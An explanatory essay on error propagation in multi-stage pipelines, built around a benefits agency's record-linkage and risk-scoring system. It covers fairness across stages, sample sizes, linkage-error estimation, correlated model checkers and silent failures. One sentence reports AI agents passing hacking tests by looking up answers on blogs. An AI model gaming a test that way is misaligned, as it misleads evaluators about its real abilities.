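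Upstream error can grow when two earlier modules start making the same mistakes. Suppose the agency's identity module links two records only if a name checker and an address checker both accept the pair. Out of 1,000 pairs of strangers, the name checker wrongly accepts 100 and the address checker wrongly accepts a different 60, so the module makes no false links. A new name checker wrongly accepts only 60 pairs, but they are the same 60 that the address checker accepts. The name checker now makes 40% fewer errors, but the identity module makes 60 false links instead of none. Retraining can't help, because both checkers give these pairs the same answers as they give true pairs.

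Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for self-driving cars. Its first module compares images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can calculate distances from the shifts. Later modules use these distances to detect cars and pedestrians.

The original first module had learned to minimize errors in distance, and a new version learned to minimize errors in the shift. On the module's own test, the average error in the shift fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two types of detector on the output of each version. The table gives their average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high if a detector finds most objects with few false alarms:

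| Detector | Original distances | "Improved" distances | Perfect distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The fourth stayed the same on this measure, but its score fell from 50.5 to 48.3 when the researchers scored only positions on the ground. The drops for cars are about one point each and are reported without margins of error, so they are weaker evidence than the drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians.

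Perfect distances helped every detector a great deal, so better distances are worth having. However, the new version's error was lower than the original's within 20 metres but higher beyond that, which didn't suit car detection because most cars in the test were relatively far away. A new identity module could fail the agency similarly if it made fewer mistakes overall but more on the few people with undeclared wages.

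The explanation for pedestrians must be different, because that test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, though, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder for them to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new version helped both. Frustum PointNet rose from 44.1 to 46.1 and Point-RCNN from 30.5 to 34.2. Point-RCNN's gain only brought it back to about the 34.4 it had scored with the original distances and training.

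### Fair stages can form an unfair pipeline

Fairness tests have the same weakness. Equal opportunity, a common standard, requires that people who deserve a good outcome have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower et al., 2017) applies this standard to hiring, where a company first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire.

Suppose 100 people in a majority group and 100 in a minority are suited to the job, but fewer of those in the minority have had help with writing a CV:

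| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job | 100 | 100 |
| Also have a good CV | 90 | 50 |
| Interviewed (80% of those with a good CV) | 72 | 40 |
| Hired (half of those interviewed) | 36 | 20 |

The interview stage gives everyone with a good CV the same chance, and the hiring stage gives every suitable interviewee the same chance. Yet a suitable person in the majority is almost twice as likely to get the job as one in the minority.

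The problem arises because the two stages define a deserving person differently. Bower and colleagues prove that fairness at each stage makes the whole pipeline fair if the company judges the interview stage by how it treats people who are suited to the job. The ratio between the groups' chances of being hired is then the product of the ratios at the two stages. By that standard, the interview stage in the example was unfair, because 72% of suitable people in one group got interviews, compared with 40% in the other.

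The agency's identity module could pass a similarly narrow test. Suppose it misses 1% of wage declarations with complete personal details and 21% of those with incomplete details, regardless of the claimant's group. If 5% of the majority's declarations and 25% of the minority's are incomplete, the module misses 2% of the majority's declarations and 6% of the minority's. These are the rates from the earlier example, where honest workers in the minority were three times as likely to receive a visit.

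Unfair stages can also cancel each other out. In one of Bower and colleagues' examples, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants are equally qualified on average. The interview stage favours the minority by a factor of three, and the hiring stage favours the majority by the same factor. The minority then gets 10% of the jobs, which matches its share of the applicants, although an auditor would find fault with both stages.

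A pipeline that compares people with one another may be unfair even if it treats them identically at each stage. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that hires teams and later promotes the best performer in each. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally good and equally likely to be hired, but the company always puts Alice on a team with someone slightly better and Bob with someone slightly worse. Bob will always be promoted and Alice never will. The company might even mean well, for instance if it puts an experienced mentor on every minority employee's team.

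Repeating a fair test can also produce unequal pass rates. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example in which everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half the people always pass and half pass 50% of the time, so the average is also 75%. If everyone may try twice and needs to pass only once, 93.75% of group B succeed but only 87.5% of group A. If everyone must pass both times, group A does better, with 62.5% succeeding compared with 56.25% of group B.

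Dwork and Ilvento regard the gap after two tries as something of a technicality, because the extra try brings everyone's chances closer together. But they conclude that testing components separately can't safely show that a system is fair or unfair.

Testing the whole pipeline would expose Alice's bad luck, but Dwork and colleagues warn that this kind of test can make some differences between groups look small. The benefits agency flags about 1% of the people it screens. If officers visit 90% of flagged people in one group and 30% in another, the gap is 60 percentage points among flagged people but only 0.6 points among everyone screened. An auditor should calculate both gaps.

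Testing the whole pipeline also gives the designers of a single stage little guidance. It ties the stages together, so the company might have to re-examine its hiring whenever it changed its promotion rules. Dwork and colleagues instead look for ways of choosing teams that stay fair under a family of later rules.

### Testing under working conditions

To measure the end-to-end error rate, the agency should run the entire pipeline on its full files, draw a random sample of people from the results, and have investigators find out the truth about each one. Running it on a small set of people instead would hide many false matches, as the patent data showed. Like the human reviewers, the investigators need information from outside the pipeline.

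The sample should have the same base rate as the population, or its precision will be as misleading as the vendor's 80% in the earlier example. If overpaid people are too rare to sample at random, the agency can test known cases separately and correct for the base rate afterwards. With base rate b, recall r and a share f of correctly paid people flagged,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

For the agency's pipeline, r is about 0.856, f is about 0.01 and b is 0.001, so about 7.9% of flags are right. Because some addresses are wrong, only 7% of visits succeed. The recall measured with this shortcut could be too high, because known cases come from past investigations, which probably caught the easier ones.

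During the test, each module should receive the actual output of the module before it, including gaps and false matches. The agency's logs should cover successes as well as failures, because a final decision can be right by luck. If the identity module attributes a stranger's wages to a claimant who is overpaid for another reason, the visit counts as a success, and the false match appears only in the log.

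Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected many examples of misleading test results. Some agents passed hacking tests by finding the answers on blogs. Others failed because a tool was missing or the grading program had a bug. In a test of airline customer service, mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how well leading agents could do when they had to pass the same task five times out of five. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend logging the grader's input, rules and decision. For the agency, that means keeping the investigators' notes as well as their verdicts.

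Before replacing a module, the agency can run the old and new pipelines on the same people. Investigators then need to check only the people whose final decision changes. Suppose a new identity module changes the decision for 300 people out of a million, and investigators find that 180 of the new decisions are right and 120 are wrong. The update has increased the number of correct decisions by 60. A self-defeating improvement would reduce that number, even if the new module did better on its own test.

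### How many cases are enough?

Ruling out rare errors takes large samples. If a pipeline fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, describes this general rule, known as the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in n trials, the upper limit for the failure rate is 3/n.

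One failure is enough to spoil this test, even for a good pipeline. The agency can plan a longer test that allows a few failures:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a pipeline with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |

A pipeline with half the allowed failure rate would usually fail the shortest test. The agency also has to choose one row before it starts testing. If it could repeat the 3,000-case test up to twenty times until it saw no failures, even a pipeline with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 64% chance of passing.

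When failures are common enough to count, testers must decide how precisely to measure their rate. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if 1% of animals truly have a bad outcome, inspectors need to sample 29,799 animals to expect an upper limit of 1.1% with 95% confidence, or 13,891 for an upper limit of 1.15%.

Slides from NIST (2015) discuss the rule of 30, a rule of thumb from research on recognizing people by their voices. With at least 30 errors, a tester can be about 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, seeing 30 errors takes about 30,000 trials. The slides warn against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because the tester would not know the sample size in advance.

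These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that testers notice every failure, but neither is guaranteed. If the 3,000 cases consist of ten monthly decisions about each of 300 people, and the identity module repeats the same links every month, the agency has in effect tested only 300 cases, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 100. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a report of zero events means little without knowing how thoroughly people looked for them. If investigators would catch only half of the wrongful visits, 3,000 visits with no known error are compatible with a true rate of 2 in 1,000.

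Overpaid people are also hard to study, because they are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 100,000 people contains only about 100 of them. If the agency's officers reach 77 of these, the true share of overpaid people they reach could be between about 69% and 85%. The same sample contains about 99,900 correctly paid people, so the share of them who are wrongly flagged could be estimated more precisely, at between about 0.94% and 1.06%. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would contribute about five overpaid people, far too few to compare with the majority.

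Few agencies could afford to investigate 100,000 people anyway. Sampling flagged and unflagged people separately is cheaper. Investigating 1,000 of the flagged would show that about 8% are overpaid, give or take 1.7 points, but not how many overpaid people the pipeline missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged people would contain only one or two who were overpaid. If investigators found none, there could still be nearly 300 among the 989,000 unflagged, by the rule of three. The pipeline's recall before the visits could then be anywhere from 74% to 100%.

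### Estimating linkage errors without knowing the truth

An investigator can visit a claimant, but to check an identity module she has to know which records belong to the same person. The agency uses the module because nobody knows this. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) describes several ways to estimate such a module's errors.

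The most informative test uses a gold standard, a subset of records with known correct answers. Harron and colleagues linked the hospital records of mothers and babies in England using details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. For 15 maternity units, another computer system had recorded the health service numbers of mother and baby together, which gave them the correct links for 72,817 babies.

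Their method had linked 71,884 of these babies to the right mother and 636 to the wrong one, and left 297 unlinked. So 0.9% of the links were false, and 98.7% of babies had the right link. Without the gold standard, an analyst would have seen only the 297 unlinked babies, less than a third of the 933 who had no link to their own mother.

A gold standard is less useful when its records don't represent the full data. The method left 0.4% of babies unlinked in these 15 units but about 2% across England, so the units probably had better data than average. Choosing records with complete identity numbers can cause the same bias, because clerks who record the number carefully may also spell the name correctly.

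The agency can estimate false matches without a gold standard by trying to link people who should have no match. For example, it could take 10,000 claimants who attended an interview last week and search for them in the register of deaths. If 12 of them link to a death record, the false match rate for living people is about 0.12%. This method doesn't measure missed matches. The rate also may not apply to people who do have a true record in the other file, because if the module keeps only the best match for each person, their own record will often score higher than a stranger's.

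Implausible links can also point to false matches. Harron and colleagues mention hospital admissions after a patient's death, men linked to caesarean sections, and a single death record linked to two people. The agency might look for claimants who apparently worked full time in one town while attending weekly appointments in another. Such checks miss the many false matches that look reasonable, and a clerk's typing error can make a correct link look impossible. The checks are also nearly useless on details that the module already uses. A module that compares sex will rarely link a man to a caesarean section, even if it links many women to the wrong one. Still, if implausible links are twice as common in one group as in another, false matches may be more common in that group too.

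Analysts can compare linked with unlinked records to learn whom the module misses. Pregnancy length was missing for 12% of the correctly linked babies but for 80% of the unlinked ones, and unlinked babies were less likely to be recorded as white. The comparison works only if every record should have a match, as every claimant should in a file of rents. It fails when checking for undeclared wages, because most claimants without a link really have no job. It also can't reveal false matches, because those are among the linked records. About 20% of the babies linked to the wrong mother were twins or other multiple births, compared with 3% of those linked correctly, but analysts needed the gold standard to find this.

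Finally, analysts can change the rules for linking and see whether their conclusions change. Harron and colleagues compared how often Black and white mothers had certain complications in childbirth. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference:

| Linking rule | Babies unlinked | Share of links that are false | Odds ratio, Black compared with white mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match weight of at least 20 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.97 |
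| Match weight of at least 45 | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.89 |
| Exact agreement only | 51.5% | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| Gold standard | | | 0.98 |

With exact agreement, the strictest rule, Black mothers seemed to have significantly fewer complications, although the gold standard showed no real difference. This rule made the fewest false links, but its result was the most misleading because it was more likely to lose the records of Black mothers with complications. An analyst without the gold standard would see that the answer depends on the rule but couldn't tell which answer is right.

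### Measuring more than average accuracy

Two systems with the same error rate can still differ in ways that matter to the people who depend on them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which researchers at Princeton released in February 2026 and later revised, proposes twelve metrics for agents built on language models, in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and the same cost |
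| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures) and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in how consistent their outcomes are. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores only 0.04. An agency could give a clerk the tasks that the first agent fails, but it couldn't tell in advance when the second would fail.

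The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily with release date, but reliability improved only moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

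Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but merely rewording the instructions made some noticeably less accurate. Recent models were better calibrated, but on the research tasks they were no better than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures. A user might therefore know that an agent is right 70% of the time without knowing which answers to check.

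The evidence covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of building the agent for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The overall reliability score also depends on how the researchers averaged the metrics. They left safety out of that average so that good results elsewhere couldn't hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is one minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, so an agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its runs still scores 0.99.

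The researchers argue that these metrics are necessary even for very capable agents, because capability ensures reliability only if the agent never fails. If it sometimes fails, it matters whether those failures are predictable.

Some of the metrics would mislead the benefits agency. Its identity and scoring modules always give the same output for the same records, so they would get a perfect score for consistency while making the same mistake about Jana every month. The discrimination score would also be high, at 0.92 out of 1, if the agency compared every overpaid person with every correctly paid one, treating a flag as higher confidence and counting a tie as half. That score doesn't depend on the base rate, and 93% of the officers' visits would still be wasted.

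Testing robustness would be more useful. The agency could swap first names and surnames in a copy of its files, change the date format or delete some postcodes, then count how many final decisions change. This would show whose decisions depend on how a clerk typed their details. The agency could also repeat reviews of the same file, since a human reviewer may be less consistent than the software. Checking for broken rules would catch a reviewer who approves a visit without calling the employer, even if the claimant turns out to have been overpaid.

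None of the twelve metrics measures how an error passes from one module to the next, which the researchers leave to future work. They also don't calculate a failure rate in the traditional engineering sense. They argue that agents can receive almost any request, so there is no fixed set of conditions in which to measure a failure rate, and that there is often no agreed definition of failure. Neither problem applies to the agency, because it knows which people it will screen and can define a wrongful visit.

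## What stops an early error from reaching the final decision?

An early error does less damage if the module that makes it also reports how uncertain its output is. Suppose a wage record belongs to claimant A with probability 0.7 and to claimant B with probability 0.3. Someone whose file contains this record has an 80% chance of being overpaid, and someone without it has a 2% chance. If the identity module simply files the record under A, her risk score is 0.8. If it passes the probability on, the scoring module can weigh both possibilities:

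0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57.

If the agency visits everyone who scores above 0.6, it sends an officer to A's home when it uses the forced link, but not when it uses the weighted score. Weighting also raises B's score from 0.02 to about 0.25, which keeps some evidence about B that a forced link would discard.

This works only if the 0.7 is calibrated. Jana's match weight corresponded to a probability of 86% in files of 100,000 people but 39% in files of a million. An agency that moved to the larger files and kept the old conversion would pass on 0.86, which gives a score of 0.69 and leads to a visit, while the correct 0.39 gives a score of 0.32. Miscalibration can also make the agency overlook people it meant to visit. This happens if 90% of the records marked 0.7 belong to the person, which makes the correct score 0.72.

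Separate probabilities for each record can mislead too. Suppose three monthly wage records each have a 0.7 probability of belonging to A. If the records were independent, the probability that at least one is hers would be 0.97, and her score would be 0.78. But three records with the same employer, name and birth date almost certainly describe one worker, so either all of them are hers or none is. The probability therefore stays at 0.7 and her score at 0.57.

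### Analysing several plausible files

Statisticians avoid this problem by producing many complete versions of the linked file. The linkage model's probabilities determine how often each version appears, so all three wage records belong to A in about 70% of versions and to B in the rest. The analyst runs the same analysis on every version and averages the results. This method, called multiple imputation, is standard for missing data, which is how Kamat and Gutman treat the unknown links.

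The spread of the results shows how much the uncertain links matter. With M versions, the variance of the averaged estimate is

T = v + (1 + 1/M) · b,

where v is the average variance within a version and b is the variance of the estimates between versions. Suppose three versions give slopes of 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38 for the relationship between wages and overpayments, each with a standard error of 0.02. The average is 0.36, and its standard error is 0.031. An analyst with only one version would have reported 0.02 and been too confident.

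But the true slope in the earlier example was 0.40. Averaging doesn't fix the flattening that false matches cause, because every version contains some.

### Correcting for mismatches

If 90% of links are right and the false ones are random, the analyst can divide the flattened slope by 0.9, which turns 0.36 back into 0.40. An analyst who wrongly believed that only 80% were right would get 0.45.

Corrections of this kind can also increase the error when the false matches aren't random. Kamat and Gutman simulated files of 600 linked records, about 12% of them false matches, in which the true slope was 1.8. With random mismatches, the uncorrected slope was 0.21 too low, and the slopes from three related corrections were almost exact. When the mismatches depended on an unrecorded factor related to both variables, the uncorrected slope was 0.10 too low, but the corrected slopes were 0.18 to 0.20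 too high.

A more flexible correction uses the outcome itself to judge each link. It assumes that a correctly linked pair follows the regression, while a wrongly linked pair combines one person's wage with a random person's overpayment. The probability that a link is right is then

p = h · f(y | x) / [h · f(y | x) + (1 − h) · g(y)].

Here h is the probability before anyone considers the overpayment y. The function f gives the likelihood of y for someone with wage x, and g gives its likelihood among people in general.

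Suppose a file shows a wage of 1,500 euros, and the regression predicts an overpayment of 600 euros for that wage, with a standard deviation of 100. Overpayments overall average 200 euros, with a standard deviation of 250. If the link starts with a 90% probability of being correct, that probability rises to 98% when the actual overpayment is 550 euros and falls below 1% when it is 200 euros. The analyst weights each pair by its probability, fits the regression again, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

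Hu and Reiter (2025), in *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage*, apply this correction to each of many plausible files and average the results. They tested it on pairs of simulated files with 500 records each, linked by name, age and occupation. The table covers the harder cases, in which only half the people appeared in both files and three of the four fields contained errors. The true slope was 3, and a sound method's 90% confidence interval should contain it about 90% of the time.

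| Share of variation the predictor explains | Typical error, averaging only | Typical error, averaging and correction | Typical error, true links known | Intervals containing the true slope, averaging only | Intervals containing the true slope, averaging and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 40% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 67% | 94% |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 84% | 90% |

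The correction did almost as well as knowing the true links when the relationship was strong, but when it was weak, the outcome gave little information about which links were false, and the correction increased the typical error. A few confirmed links helped a great deal. In another weak case, with fewer errors in the fields, the correction's typical error was 0.44, about twice that of averaging alone, and five confirmed links reduced it to 0.21, about the same as averaging.

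Hu and Reiter linked households in the Bank of Italy's 1995 and 1998 surveys to measure how well a household's earlier income predicted its later income. They took names and birth dates from an artificial dataset because the surveys provided none. The true links gave a coefficient of 0.70. When names were left out of the linking, only about 60% of the links were correct. Averaging then gave a coefficient of 0.26, while the corrected estimate was 0.71.

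With the names, about 97% of links were right, and averaging alone gave 0.67. The correction gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.80. The corrected coefficient was further from 0.70 than the uncorrected one, although Hu and Reiter conclude that their method does no harm when linkage is good. Perhaps the method treated some households whose incomes had really changed as false matches, which would make incomes look more stable than they were. That would be a concern for an agency searching for unusual cases, because the correction could discount them.

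The method also depends on a suitable regression model, and it can reduce the weight of false links but can't restore missed ones.

### Estimating the effect of a policy

Mismatches also distort estimates of what a policy achieves, such as how much a reminder to report wages lowers overpayments.

*Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (Slawski, 2025) adapts the same kind of correction to this problem. Its simulations used 1,000 people, a third of them mismatched, and a true effect of 3. A standard regression that ignored the mismatches was off by 0.28 to 1.28, depending on which variables came from which file. The corrected version was almost exactly right on average, but its estimates varied about 1.6 times as much as they would have with perfect links. That made it roughly as precise as a perfectly linked sample 40% as large.

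In those simulations, the correction used the right model of the outcome. When the model was wrong, the estimates were off by 6% to 14%. Slawski removed nearly all of this bias with an audit sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 links, each known to be correct or incorrect, but the estimates then varied almost six times as much. The method also assumes that the auditor never mislabels a link, an assumption the Ministry of Justice doesn't make about its own staff.

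Ignoring mismatched records doesn't always change an estimate much. Slawski deliberately mismatched about 15% of the records in a real dataset on weight gain after people stopped smoking. The estimated effect was 3.4 to 3.5 kilograms without mismatches, and 3.3 to 3.4 kilograms when mismatches were present but ignored. In this test, each person's smoking status and weight gain came from the same file, so the mismatches affected only background details such as age and education.

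These corrections can give the agency a better scoring model, but they don't remove a stranger's wages from Jana's file.

### Letting later evidence revise a match

A joint model estimates the links and the relationship between the variables together, so evidence from a later step can change an earlier match. *Generalized Bayesian Record Linkage and Regression with Exact Error Propagation* (Steorts, Tancredi and Liseo, 2018) presents such a model. It scores every possible combination of links and slope by multiplying how well the links fit the names and birth dates, how well the links and slope fit the outcomes, and how plausible both were beforehand. A link between two similar names therefore becomes less probable if it produces an unlikely outcome.

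In the example of claimants A and B, the wage record has a 0.7 probability of belonging to A and a 0.3 probability of belonging to B. Suppose the agency then learns something five times as likely if the record is B's than if it is A's, such as a wage that fits B's trade much better. The probability that the record is A's drops to 0.32, and her risk score drops to 0.27. In a one-way pipeline, this information would arrive too late to affect the link.

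Steorts and colleagues tested the joint model on 500 artificial records describing 450 people. In one experiment, the outcome was in one file and the predictor in another. When they accepted the most likely links and then ran the regression, just three false matches strongly biased the slope. The joint model's estimates were close to those from the true links. It also made fewer false matches, an improvement they call the feedback effect, with almost no change in missed matches. In another experiment with more than one predictor, false and missed matches both fell.

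This is encouraging, but 500 records is far fewer than a national file contains, and feedback may matter less than the choice of linkage model. Kamat and Gutman compared several models on simulated files in which only 20% of the people in the smaller file appeared in the larger one. With random errors in the names and birth years, adding feedback to one model reduced the average bias in the slope from 0.28 to 0.24, while a different model without feedback had almost no bias.

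The joint model of Steorts and colleagues also assumes that, once the links are known, the identifying details have no further connection with the outcomes. Postcodes would violate this assumption because they are related to wages. If a known overpayment raises the model's probability that a wage record belongs to a claimant, an investigator would be reasoning in a circle by citing that link as independent evidence that the agency overpaid her.

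*Posterior Prototyping* (Kaplan, Betancourt and Steorts, 2018) proposes a method that is less demanding to run than a joint model and completes the linkage before the analysis. In each plausible version of the links, it picks the most representative record for each person. A record picked in 700 of 1,000 versions gets a weight of 0.7 in the later analysis. The weights carry the uncertainty forward, but the later analysis can't revise the links. Analysts can also keep only records with weights above 0.5, which is simpler but brings back a yes-or-no decision about each record.

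Limited access to records is another obstacle. Hu and Reiter point out that joint methods need all the records from both files, while outside analysts often receive only the finished links.

Researchers applied a similar idea to language software in the 2000s. A program may first work out a sentence's grammar and then use that to decide who did what to whom. If it keeps only the most likely grammatical reading, an early mistake can ruin every later step. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng instead drew many samples from each stage and carried them through the pipeline. This improved results on labelling the roles of words in a sentence and on judging whether one text implies another.

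### Leaving uncertain cases undecided

A pipeline can also abstain, which means leaving an uncertain case for a person to decide. Fellegi and Sunter's two thresholds do this for links, and the agency could do the same with risk scores.

Suppose the identity module proposes 10,000 links: 8,000 with a 99% probability of being correct, 1,500 with 90% and 500 with 70%. If these probabilities are calibrated, 380 of the links are false. A reviewer with access to outside information catches 90% of the false links she checks but also rejects 5% of the true ones.

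| Links that the agency reviews | Number of reviews | False links left | True links rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 380 | 0 |
| Probability below 80% | 500 | 245 | 18 |
| Probability below 95% | 2,000 | 110 | 85 |
| All | 10,000 | 38 | 481 |

Reviewing the 500 least certain links removes 27 false links per 100 reviews. The next 1,500 reviews remove 9 per 100, and the last 8,000 remove fewer than 1 per 100. Reviewing every link leaves the fewest false links, but the reviewer then rejects more true links than the module originally had false links.

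The best cutoff depends on what the agency uses the links for, because rejecting a true link does the same harm as missing it.

Abstention helps only if nothing bad happens while a case waits. If the agency suspends payments until a clerk can review the case, an honest claimant loses money because her record was unclear. People with incomplete or frequently misread details would wait most often.

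Abstention also misses wrong outputs that look certain. A rule that sends only doubtful links to a reviewer would not flag the record that scored 37.0 after a clerk misfiled one Jana's change of address.

### A second check needs its own source

As with the two clerks described earlier, a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. For two checks with the same miss rate q and a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

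q² + ρ · q · (1 − q).

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% when the checks are independent, 3.7% when their misses have a correlation of 0.3, and 8.2% at a correlation of 0.8. At 0.8, most of the benefit of the second check is lost.

Having a second language model check the first one's work is inexpensive, but it helps less when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

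Weaker models can also make a vote less accurate, so correlation isn't the only possible reason. But if the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 80% of the time would have been right on more than 99% of questions.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may therefore reduce the checker's errors but make the remaining ones more like the first model's.

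*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3 and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

That conclusion may be too strong, because forecasting errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. If two perfect forecasters give an event a 70% chance and it happens, both are off by 0.3. Their errors would be perfectly correlated simply because the future was uncertain. The Colombian results are better evidence for the agency, since those questions had known answers.

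Agreement between data sources can be just as misleading. Suppose the agency thinks a new address for Jana is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a confirmation from another office multiplies the odds by ten. One confirmation raises the probability to 91%, and two independent ones raise it to 99%. If both offices copied the address from the same form, the second confirmation leaves the probability at 91%. To tell these cases apart, the agency has to record where each address originally came from as well as which office supplied it.

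A human reviewer or a second model that sees only the joined file can catch a careless reading of it, but not a convincing false match.

### Finding failures that look normal

Some errors affect a whole pipeline for days because every module still appears to work. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents (97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies) in systems made of several AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed its routine health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to discover these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

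In one company's system, a search component found documents and a language model answered questions from them. The search component compared questions with documents by converting each text into a list of numbers. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new conversion model but left the questions on the old one, which made the comparisons meaningless. The search component still returned the usual number of documents, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

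Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced 23 kinds of fault, running each 100 times with and without each safeguard. The table gives their results for four safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it does | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gate | Checks one component's output before the next uses it | Caught 73% of silent failures | Typically 0.12 seconds per request |
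| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after 5 failures in 30 seconds and supplies a standard reply | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Standard replies for 30 seconds |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether a correctly formatted output makes sense | Caught 81% of errors that passed format checks | 0.08 to 0.15 seconds |

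A quality gate could have stopped the search failure. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents had dropped from 0.78 to 0.41, and the gate in the experiments rejected anything below 0.62. A circuit breaker that counted only crashes would have missed the failure because the component never crashed. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that circuit breakers also monitor output quality.

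Systems with at least three safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this is a weak baseline. Many teams already retry failed requests after increasingly long pauses, so the improvement over ordinary practice could be smaller. Paul and Nandy also used a single test system, outside live operation, and took the faults from their own list of known failures, so unfamiliar faults might be harder to catch.

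They don't report how often the gates block good outputs, which the agency would need to know before installing one. As in the earlier checker example, even a low rate of false alarms can outweigh the benefit of catching errors when most outputs are right.

The agency could still adapt the idea. It might track the share of joined files that contain two different birth dates and stop sending out officers if that share suddenly rose from 2% to 9%. It could also wait a week between flagging people and visiting them, to give silent failures time to surface. But the search failure was discovered because a user complained, and claimants can't complain about a visit that hasn't happened yet. The waiting period would help only if someone used it to check a sample of the cases.

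A gate that monitors averages would also miss Jana's false match, because one mixed-up file hardly changes an average over a million people. To catch it, the gate has to check each flagged file separately, for example by looking for two postcodes in the same month. That check works only if the identity module keeps both postcodes when it joins the records.
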